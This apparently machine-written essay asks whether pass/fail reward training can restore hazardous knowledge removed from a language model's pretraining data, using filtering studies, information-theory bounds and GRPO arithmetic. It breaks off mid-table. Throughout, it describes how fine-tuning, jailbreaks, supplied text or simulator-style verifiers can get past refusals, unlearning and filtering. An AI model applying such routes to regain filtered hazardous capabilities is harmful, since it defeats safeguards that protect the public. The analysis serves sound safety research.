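# Can pass/fail rewards teach a model the hazardous knowledge that was filtered out of its training data?

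## Filtered training data and training by outcome reward

A large language model gets most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Chemical facts help predict the next token in a chemistry textbook, so a model trained on many chemistry textbooks becomes able to answer chemistry questions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, train it to refuse certain requests, and train it with rewards on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

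Before pretraining starts, data filtering removes text on subjects like biological weapons or breaking into computers. A model pretrained on the remaining text is called a filtered model. It then goes through post-training, part of which uses rewards that record only whether an attempt succeeded. If such rewards could teach the model the facts that were filtered out, a developer might undo the filtering by accident. Someone who had downloaded the model could also undo it on purpose, without having any hazardous documents.

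### Why developers filter

The usual safeguard is refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and changes only how the model responds to requests for it. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts worded to evade the training) or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of data). Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to erase a subject from a finished model. Rathi and Radford (2026) reviewed these attempts in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and found that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. They attribute this to capabilities being extremely hard to remove once a model has gained them in pretraining.

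The difficulty is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and modify. No one can recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a non-profit lab that releases such models, gives the intuition for filtering, which is that even a fully jailbroken model is little help with a subject it has no knowledge of.

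Companies have begun filtering hazardous material out of training data. OpenAI filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model's documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025). In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks on which the model trains by reward). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, modestly below the 90.5% of a similar version without these measures but still above its predecessor. Because the filtered model had both removals, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of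 either one alone.

### What filtering achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of the idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and 550 billion tokens of training data. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. The models had the same architecture and amount of training but differed in what the filter had removed, so a gap between their scores measures the filter's effect.

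The filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of specialist terms that another language model had extracted from hazard-related biology papers. About nine in ten documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stayed in the training data. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish hazard-related text from ordinary biology. The most thorough version of this procedure increased training computation by less than 1%. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final 50 billion it kept flagged documents that the classifier labelled harmless.

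The researchers tested with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they built two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other, a "cloze" version of 1,076 questions, never showed the options together and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Chance is 25% on both. MMLU, in the last column, is a broad test of general knowledge.

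| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores on the cloze questions to chance or very near it, with almost no loss of general knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept half or more of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of that may be skill at multiple-choice tests and some may be knowledge that got through the filter, and the scores alone cannot separate the two. There was also little knowledge to remove, since the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze test. The team had stopped training once their baseline reached 50% on the public version of the benchmark.

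The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers, over about 10,000 training steps. The test questions came from the same body of papers, so this was close to ideal study material. The filtered models improved but still scored clearly below the unfiltered one. A competing safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity whenever the hazardous subject comes up, failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. It failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which did not change the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's advantage over earlier safeguards at more than a factor of ten.

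They cautioned that the extra computation that factor implies is a weak barrier, because anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run ten thousand. They expected good text on the subject to be the scarce resource, and noted that the test and its accompanying papers had cost more than $200,000 to assemble. This matters for training by reward, which requires a way to check attempts but no such text.

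Filtering did not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model with it. Because these models lacked the facts but could still read and apply them, the researchers recommended filtering as one layer of protection among several. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail the questions even with the abstract present, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

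The lead author has since become more pessimistic. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune on relevant data or supply it in the prompt, and worried that the 2025 paper had painted "a too rosy picture". The paper's measurements still hold, but O'Brien now thinks a capable model adds more for someone who already has the documents. That contribution looked small with the chatbots of 2025 and looks large now that models can carry out the work themselves.

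Two other experiments support the same conclusion with different methods. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to flag documents with content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models without those documents. Accuracy on hazard-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would score 25%, this drop removed a third of the margin over chance. There was no significant loss on the harmless tests.

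Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. At the largest size, the model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the equivalent reduction was about 30 times. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models.

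Results are less encouraging for models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and found that the models became worse at predicting viral proteins' properties. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model. Protein models are small and specialised, so that cost does not carry over to language models, but the result suggests that filtering is much less effective against someone who has the right data.

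### Learning from success and failure

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems. The developer supplies the problems and a verifier that scores each attempt, such as an answer key, a program that runs the model's code, a simulator, or a laboratory test. An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, including any tool use. At the end of each episode, the verifier returns an outcome reward, a single number that is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the basic form of the method, the model trains on no correct solutions except those it produces itself.

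As an invented example, suppose the lighthouse at Pellmere has 212 steps. The problem is "How many steps does the lighthouse at Pellmere have?", and the verifier checks the model's number against an answer key, which lists 212.

Training then uses a policy gradient, a method that makes the model's own outputs more or less likely according to their reward. A common variety is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It was later used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). One round of GRPO works as follows.

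1. The model answers the same problem several times, say eight. Its outputs involve chance, so the answers differ. These eight attempts form a group.
2. The verifier scores each attempt. Suppose two of the eight say 212 and earn 1, and the other six earn 0.
3. The training program turns rewards into advantages. An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, and GRPO takes the group's average as the baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

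   advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73. Each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model can change in one update.

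After many rounds the pass rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, climbs from its initial quarter towards certainty.

*FIPO* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained alternative to GRPO, points out that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt, whatever that token contributed. If a successful answer began with a wrong remark about the lighthouse's colour, the update would make that remark more likely along with the number. Only averaging over many attempts separates the tokens that helped from those that didn't.

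A harder limit applies when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If all eight guesses about Pellmere are wrong, the average reward is 0, each reward equals the average, and every advantage is 0, so the rewards don't change the model. *RePO* (2025) notes that the training signal fades in this way mostly on problems that are far too easy or far too hard for the current model.

Even if the method did penalise wrong answers in such a group, that would help only a little. If the model guessed 180, the penalty would make 180 less likely, but the freed probability would go mostly to other numbers the model already favoured, and the update would not single out the correct answer, 212.

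### Coins, dice and the argument from thin rewards

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the information gained from learning the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Learning the result of a fair die roll gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, because there are six equally likely results instead of two.

Entropy is the average information gained by learning an uncertain outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected one.

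Suppose a player guesses the number on a die hidden under a cup, and a referee who has looked replies only "right" or "wrong". "Right" gives the player 2.58 bits, as much as seeing the die, but it comes one time in six. "Wrong" rules out one of the six possibilities, which gives log₂(6/5), or 0.26 bits. On average the reply gives 0.65 bits, about a quarter of what the player would learn by lifting the cup.

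Fine-tuning on text gives the model the correct answer. The sentence "The lighthouse at Pellmere has 212 steps" contains the number, so training on it raises the probability of that number, whatever the model would have guessed. If the model had thought 200 different step counts equally likely, a single reading of the sentence provides 7.6 bits of information. A pass/fail reward can carry at most one bit per episode, and it carries far less while the model is almost always wrong. The argument is that outcome rewards carry too little information to restore filtered knowledge, and that they can only strengthen what a model sometimes produces, not supply a fact that the filter kept out.

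The *Deep Ignorance* results are weaker evidence than they seem that pass/fail rewards cannot teach a model filtered knowledge. Training a filtered model on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject did not bring it up to the level of an unfiltered one, and a pass/fail reward carries far less information than a paper. But most of those tokens were irrelevant to any particular test question, whereas reward training directly optimizes whatever the verifier scores. A run can also include a great many episodes, so the total signal may be large even though each reward carries little information.

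The argument also depends on the fact being absent, meaning that the model neither stored it nor can derive it from what it did store. Filters miss documents, so a fact that slipped through may remain in the weights as a latent fact, one that the model rarely produces when asked. A rare success is enough for a policy gradient to start reinforcing it. A commenter replying to O'Brien also objected that a sufficiently good reasoner might rebuild removed knowledge from general physics and chemistry, and that no filter could prevent this without damaging the model's general ability. How well this works must depend on the kind of fact, since a good deal of engineering follows from general principles but the number of steps in a particular lighthouse does not.

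The main counter-argument concerns where the reward comes from, rather than how little information a single reward carries. An answer key for the Pellmere lighthouse contains only the number of steps, and a model can learn that number from it only by guessing correctly. Suppose instead that the verifier is a simulator of the lighthouse, in which a climber takes as many steps as the model proposes, and the reward falls by one for each step between the climber and the lamp room. A proposal of 180 earns −32, so the right answer must be 148 or 212, and one more attempt decides between them. The reward is still a single number at the end of an episode, but it depends on the structure of the building, and a model trained on it can work out that structure in a few attempts.

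Real verifiers fall at various points between the answer key and the simulator. A program that tests whether an exploit works runs the software under attack, and a laboratory assay measures real chemistry or biology. Either can contain information that was never in the training text, so filtering the text would not remove it. Some verifiers also return error messages or readings during the episode. A model with a search tool may find the missing document, which recreates the open-book condition in which filtered models did nearly as well as unfiltered ones. A developer who took this counter-argument seriously would want to filter the training tasks as well as the text, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro.

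## How many bits a pass/fail reward can carry

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit. John Schulman gave a short proof of this in *LoRA Without Regret*, a post that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. Schulman wanted to know how large a change to a model's weights reinforcement learning needs, but his proof concerns how much a single training update can depend on the information in the verifier, so it applies directly to filtered knowledge.

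### The derivation

The proof uses four quantities:

- R is the reward function, the rule by which the verifier scores attempts. For the lighthouse at Pellmere, R comes down to the number in the answer key. The model does not know R.
- S is a direction of change. It contains one number for every weight in the model, and together these numbers describe how to adjust the weights so that the text the model has just written becomes more likely. In symbols, S = ∇ log p(τ), where τ is the text of the episode, p(τ) is the probability the model gave it, and ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight.
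- Adv is the advantage, a single number.
- G is the update to the weights. In the basic policy gradient, G = S × Adv.

I(G; R) is the mutual information between the update G and the reward function R, which is the average number of bits an observer of G would learn about R. The observer already knows the model's current weights and all its earlier training, so only new information counts. The proof has three steps.

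1. I(G; R) ≤ I((S, Adv); R). The training program computes G from S and Adv and looks at nothing else. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a calculation cannot add information about R that its inputs lacked.
2. I((S, Adv); R) = I(S; R) + I(Adv; R | S). The information in a pair equals the information in S plus whatever Adv adds for someone who already knows S. The term I(S; R) is zero, because the model wrote its text before the verifier scored it, and the text and the current weights fully determine S. Only the term for the advantage remains.
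3. I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv). Learning the value of a quantity cannot give more information, on average, than the entropy of that quantity.

With a pass/fail reward and a baseline fixed in advance, the advantage has two possible values, so its entropy is at most one bit. The model therefore gets at most one bit from learning that it passed or failed, regardless of its size or the length of the episode. If the advantage could take B different values, the limit would be log₂ B bits.

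GRPO takes its baseline from the other attempts in the group, so it makes more sense to count bits per group than per attempt. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound for k attempts at one problem of k times the entropy of a single reward, which is at most k bits. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the debate that Schulman's claim started, derives a lower upper bound for problems with only one right answer. Eight attempts at the Pellmere question produce up to eight different numbers, and either one of them is right or none is, so there are at most nine outcomes, which carry at most log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. If the model assigns equal probability to 200 step counts and makes eight different guesses, the group carries only 0.36 bits on average, because all eight guesses will probably be wrong. GRPO doesn't use all of that information,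 since eight failures rule out eight numbers but produce no update.

Step 2 assumes that S gives no new information about R. This holds when the model writes its answer using only its weights, because whatever it already knew about R is part of the history. The assumption fails if a tool gives the model text about the world during the episode, because that text can affect S.

Schulman also warned that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients, not to learning by trial and error in general. An algorithm that trains the model to predict what it observes, and so to build up a picture of its environment, could extract much more information from the same episode. The limit still matters here because GRPO and its close relatives, the usual methods for training language models on verifiable tasks, are policy gradient methods.

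### The effect of the pass rate

A pass/fail reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For a pass rate p, its entropy is

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

Supervised learning trains the model on the right answer itself, which provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The lower that probability, the more bits the answer provides.

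| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass/fail reward | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 19.9 |

The less a model knows, the more it learns from a correct answer and the less it learns from a reward. At a pass rate of one in a hundred, the correct answer carries about 80 times as much information as the average reward. At one in a million, it carries more than 900,000 times as much.

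A pass/fail reward can never add information to the correct answer, because anyone who has seen the answer can work out whether a guess would pass. The reward only seems to carry more information when the pass rate is above one half. At a pass rate of 0.99, for example, the formulas give 0.081 bits for the reward and 0.014 for the correct answer. Comparing these figures is misleading because the first is an average over passes and failures, while the second is the value of one expected answer.

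The low end of the table matters more than it appears to because training usually improves a pass rate by multiples. A model that goes from one in a million to one in ten must improve tenfold five times, and each reward carries less than a tenth of a bit on average until the last of those improvements. Pretraining can make the same improvements using direct information about the answer, while reward training has almost none to use.

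### Bits per unit of computation

Long episodes widen the gap, because a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates the gap.

A model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token, or about 11 bits once it has learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, it learns closer to 3 bits, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. A pass/fail reward gives less than 0.0001 bits per token for a reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens, and less than 0.000001 for an agent's attempt at a long task, which may run to a million tokens. Overall, according to the essay, a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from these rewards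 than from pretraining.

The essay checks the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing GPT-4's storage capacity by the number of tokens in its training data. It assumes about a trillion parameters of roughly 30 bits each and ten trillion tokens, which gives the same figure. This match is weak support, because networks store less than 30 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines cited experiments in which the maximum was about 2 bits. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times the per-token ceiling for a pass/fail reward on a 10,000-token episode.

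Oxford AIGI cautioned that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. It added that partial credit could raise the limit for rewards, and that much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little value to anyone.

For missing facts, a pass rate close to zero is a bigger problem than the length of the episode. A model can answer a question about a lighthouse in ten tokens, so at a pass rate of one half it would get a tenth of a bit per token, which is not far below pretraining. But when the pass rate is close to zero, the reward carries almost no information, however short the answer is.

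### Totals for whole training runs

Multiplying the limit by the number of episodes gives a ceiling for a whole run. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that learned from rewards without worked examples, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Its rewards over those 5.3 million episodes carried at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

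Both totals are high estimates because they assume a full bit from every episode. If each of the 10,000 problems has a single right answer, the group ceiling from *sft v rl* is log₂ 33, or about 5 bits per problem. This lowers the first total from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers. Text typically carries about one bit per token for a trained language model, so those papers held roughly 300 million bits, more than 50 times the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The real figure was probably higher, because a filtered model would predict papers on the missing subject less accurately than ordinary text.

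Still, 5.3 million bits is enough to specify the step counts of almost 700,000 lighthouses at 7.6 bits each, so the length of a modern training run does not rule out restoring a filtered subject. The pass rate is a much tighter constraint. If a model succeeded once in a million attempts, a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would carry about 114 bits in total. A fact that hard to guess takes about 20 bits to specify, so 114 bits is enough for five or six such facts.

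### Evidence from very small updates

If a run delivers few bits, a small change to the model should be able to hold them. Several teams have measured how small that change can be. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only these thin matrices, which together form an adapter. Their width is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, the lowest possible, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million.

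Thinking Machines trained adapters of different ranks for Llama on two sets of mathematics problems and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each. They chose Llama because Qwen, the usual alternative, was pretrained on data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the rewards. Training rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. In a larger experiment on harder problems, adapters of every size learned at almost the same pace as full training.

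In supervised training, by contrast, small adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity. Schulman had predicted this difference from the bit count, since 3 million parameters is almost ten times the 320,000 bits the rewards could supply.

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random matrices to spread the effect of a handful of trained parameters across the whole network. Reward training of just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, reward training reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87% of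 the improvement from full training.

The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so its rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but most of the benefit fitted into 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in their first experiments, but 88% in the earlier work from which they took its score for a second set. This 12-point gap supports their explanation, because it suggests that much of the first improvement came from the format of the questions and answers. The effect was also weaker for Llama than for Qwen, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

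*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) tested compression beyond mathematics. The researchers used rewards to train separate 4-billion-parameter "teachers" in mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and turning questions into database queries. They then trained a "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate each teacher token by token, and rounded the adapter's numbers to five possible values. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy with adapters that were, on average, 14,796 times more compressible.

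The team wanted small adapters because of a theorem that guarantees a minimum accuracy on new problems of the same kind. The guarantee gets stronger as the compressed update gets smaller. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the untrained model. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from the investment firm that sponsored the work, gives the compressed update's size as a few kilobytes, over 500 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter.

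That size agrees well with the bit count. Each teacher trained for 200 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, for a total of 102,400 episodes. In the three subjects with pass/fail rewards, the rewards carried at most 12.8 kilobytes of information per teacher.

The general-knowledge result is the most relevant to filtering. The 439,000 questions included medical and legal ones, and the model improved on questions it had not trained on. A few kilobytes can hold only a few thousand facts the size of Pellmere's step count, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of knowledge the model already had. This evidence is indirect because the students learned by imitation, which supplies far more information than rewards do. When the team trained the same small adapters directly by reward, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average. Compression also reduced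 accuracy by 6–11% in every subject except database queries, and that loss may include any facts the teachers had picked up.

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that reward training needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With a very small (rank-1) adapter, it scored 40.5%, the same as before training, compared with 42.5% with a rank-32 adapter and 44.9% with full training.

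I would not put much weight on the two points between rank 1 and rank 32.

 

The same rank-32 adapter also scored 40.5% when the team switched from a variant of GRPO to plain GRPO, and they described the differences between algorithms as statistically insignificant. An adapter can be hard to train even when it has enough capacity for the information. The team used one learning rate for every method in the main comparison, whereas Thinking Machines found that adapters need about ten times the rate that suits full training.

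Earlier research found that the gains from reward training lie mainly in the rank-1 part of the change to each weight matrix, which is the change's single largest component. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), that component carries mathematical reasoning but not the model's other knowledge.

These results are consistent with Schulman's limit but don't prove it. The limit is on how much information the rewards can give the model, while the adapter experiments measure how small a change to the model is enough to produce the benefit. Some tasks may need only a small change no matter how much information training supplies, which would explain the results equally well. The models could also solve some of the problems before training. None of the experiments tested whether rewards could teach a fact that the model lacked.

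### Two objections to the bit count

The one-bit limit holds even though an update is a list of billions of numbers, because nearly all of the update's content comes from the model's own text. The answer key can affect the weights only through the number that multiplies S. Suppose the answer key for Pellmere lists 212 in one world and 230 in another. If the model answers 180, S is the same in both worlds and the reward is 0 in both, so the two updates are identical. If the model answers 212, S is again the same in both worlds, and the updates differ only in the multiplier.

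One bit can still have a large effect on behaviour. If a model already knows Welsh, a few rewards for answering in Welsh could get it to use the whole language. The limit applies to information about the reward function, and does not restrict how much latent knowledge an update can elicit.

The other objection is that a rare success carries far more than one bit, but the one-bit limit applies to the average over episodes. Rishabh Agarwal, one of the researchers quoted in *sft v rl*, argued that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right about a single episode, since a one-in-a-million success carries 19.9 bits. A million attempts at those odds contain one such success on average, and the failures add about 1.4 bits in total. Dividing the combined bits by a million gives the 0.00002 bits in the table, which therefore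 already includes the rare success.

GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage, but it measures rarity only within the group. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes among eight gets +1. A success that had a one-in-a-million chance gets the same +2.65 as one that had a one-in-eight chance, if each is the only success in its group of eight.

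A developer who already has the rare solution can train on it directly and give the model all 19.9 bits at once. Someone who has to find it by sampling also goes through many failed episodes, which bring the average back below one bit per episode. For a filtered subject, such a large gain from a single solution is readily available mainly to people who already have the missing documents, and they could fine-tune on those instead.

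### Few bits, aimed at the task

A stronger reply accepts the bit count but questions how much it matters. If rewards carry so little information, it is odd that they work so quickly. The teachers that Zhu and colleagues trained had finished improving after 200 steps. The proposed explanation is that some bits are more useful than others. To predict a chemistry textbook, a model has to learn the author's phrasing, the layout and the order of topics as well as the chemistry. Most of those bits don't help solve a chemistry problem, whereas a reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded.

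Morris and colleagues add that averaging over many attempts separates the helpful features of the text from the irrelevant ones. A worked solution does not show which features matter, so a model in supervised training has to store all of them. This would explain why 13 numbers were enough for reward training but not for supervised training.

The argument also explains why rewards work only on a model that is already capable. A few relevant bits are enough if the model needs only a small change, so pretraining must first teach it most of what the task requires. Pass/fail rewards could not teach a model a language from scratch, because that takes an enormous number of bits even if every one is relevant.

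Pass/fail rewards are well suited to training skills. Suppose a model sometimes checks its arithmetic. Checking helps on thousands of different problems, so the rewards from all of them push the weights in the same direction. The model already knows how to check, so training only has to make it check more often, which takes few bits.

Unrelated facts do not have this advantage. The number of steps at Pellmere answers one question, and rewards for questions about other lighthouses don't help a model learn it. If a model has to learn the step counts of 1,000 unrelated lighthouses, each with 200 equally likely values, it needs about 7,600 bits. Better aim cannot reduce that number, because the task requires all of those bits. Oxford AIGI similarly concludes that reinforcement learning in general produces great depth in a narrow task but little breadth. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman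 at single Atari games, yet training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

Reward training could therefore use a small number of bits to make a filtered model much better at planning, checking its work and using tools, while leaving most of the missing facts missing. Facts that follow from a common rule are the exception. If every lighthouse on the coast had exactly two steps per foot of height, and the questions gave the heights, a model could learn one rule instead of 1,000 step counts, and rewards from every lighthouse would help teach it that rule. A small number of reward bits could restore more of a filtered subject that consists largely of such rules than of one that consists largely of unrelated facts.

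## Why a missing fact costs guesses rather than bits

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers that held far more information than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards could have carried, but a model doesn't need everything in those papers. If a filtered model lacks 1,000 key facts and each takes 20 bits to specify, it needs 20,000 bits. The rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run could have carried at most 5.3 million bits, and 20,000 is less than half a percent of that. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't settle whether rewards can restore a filtered subject.

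What stands in the way is the pass rate, since a model that has to guess a fact it never saw almost always fails.

### Guessing a 20-bit fact

A 20-bit fact is one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely answers. Twenty yes/no questions are enough to find it if each one, such as "Is it in the first half of the list?", rules out half of the remaining answers and so provides one bit of information. With a pass/fail reward, the model can only guess one specific answer at a time. Almost every guess is wrong, and each wrong guess rules out only one answer.

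A model that guesses blindly therefore needs about a million episodes, on average, to guess the fact correctly once. After 1,048,576 guesses there is still a 37% chance that all of them were wrong, and it takes about three million to bring that chance down to 5%. For 1,000 such facts, the average is about a billion episodes, nearly 200 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had.

Making a fact one bit longer adds one bit to the information the model needs, but doubles the average number of guesses needed to find it. A guesser that never repeated a wrong answer would need half as many guesses on average. GRPO doesn't get this saving, because when every answer in a group fails, the model isn't updated and keeps sampling the same likely answers.

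Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of guesses a model needs. If what it already knows narrows each fact to 64 equally likely candidates, it needs about 64 guesses per fact, or 64,000 episodes for all 1,000 facts. That is about 1% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. Filters leave most of the neighbouring science in place, so some removed facts may be recoverable in this few guesses. The number of guesses for each fact depends on the model's answer space, which is the set of answers it might give, weighted by how likely it is to give each one.

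The weighting can also slow the model's search. Suppose the model has narrowed Pellmere's step count to 64 numbers but answers 180 in 99 attempts out of 100. Only one attempt in 100 then tests another number, and the average number of guesses needed to find 212 rises from 64 to about 6,300. In general, the average is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, however few alternatives remain.

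*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports a small experiment consistent with this arithmetic. A simple neural network had to memorize one value. With pass/fail rewards, it took 19 episodes when there were 10 options, 129 when there were 100 and 599 when there were 500. With supervised learning, it took two episodes in every case. The reward-trained network always needed somewhat more episodes than there were options, as one would expect if it first had to guess the value and then needed a few more rewards to learn it. The same test failed on a language model with a billion parameters. Only 3 of 120 runs converged, which the post attributes to poor settings, such as a learning rate that was too low.

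### Five choices at once

Suppose the foghorn at Pellmere sounds a call of five notes, and each note is one of 16 pitches. There are 16⁵ possible calls, which is again 1,048,576. If the verifier rewards the model only when all five notes are right, the model needs about a million guesses.

If the verifier instead rewards each note separately, the model can find the five notes one at a time, with at most 16 tries for each and 80 in total. The call still takes 20 bits to specify, but the numbers of options for the five notes now add instead of multiplying.

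Even rewarding just the total number of correct notes helps a great deal. A random call gets at least one note right 28% of the time, so about 92% of groups of eight random attempts contain different rewards, and GRPO can learn from them. With the all-or-nothing reward, only about one group in 131,000 contains a success.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns. For an answer of N tokens with k options for each token, the number of reward checks needed to learn from outcome rewards can grow like k^N. If a verifier checks the answer after every token, the number grows only like N × k. The k^N result covers any method that learns from outcome rewards alone, not just policy gradients. It applies in the worst case, where the base model (the model before reward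 training) does no better than guessing. If the base model already gives the right answer with probability α, about 1/α checks are enough, apart from factors that depend on how cleanly the task separates right from wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) contains a similar lower bound.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model did better across most of the difficulty range, but both versions failed completely on the hardest problems.

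Tests on real language models show the same effect of partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used pass/fail rewards to train models to produce one exact film quotation. They measured how often each model produced it in 10,000 samples before and after training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
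| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

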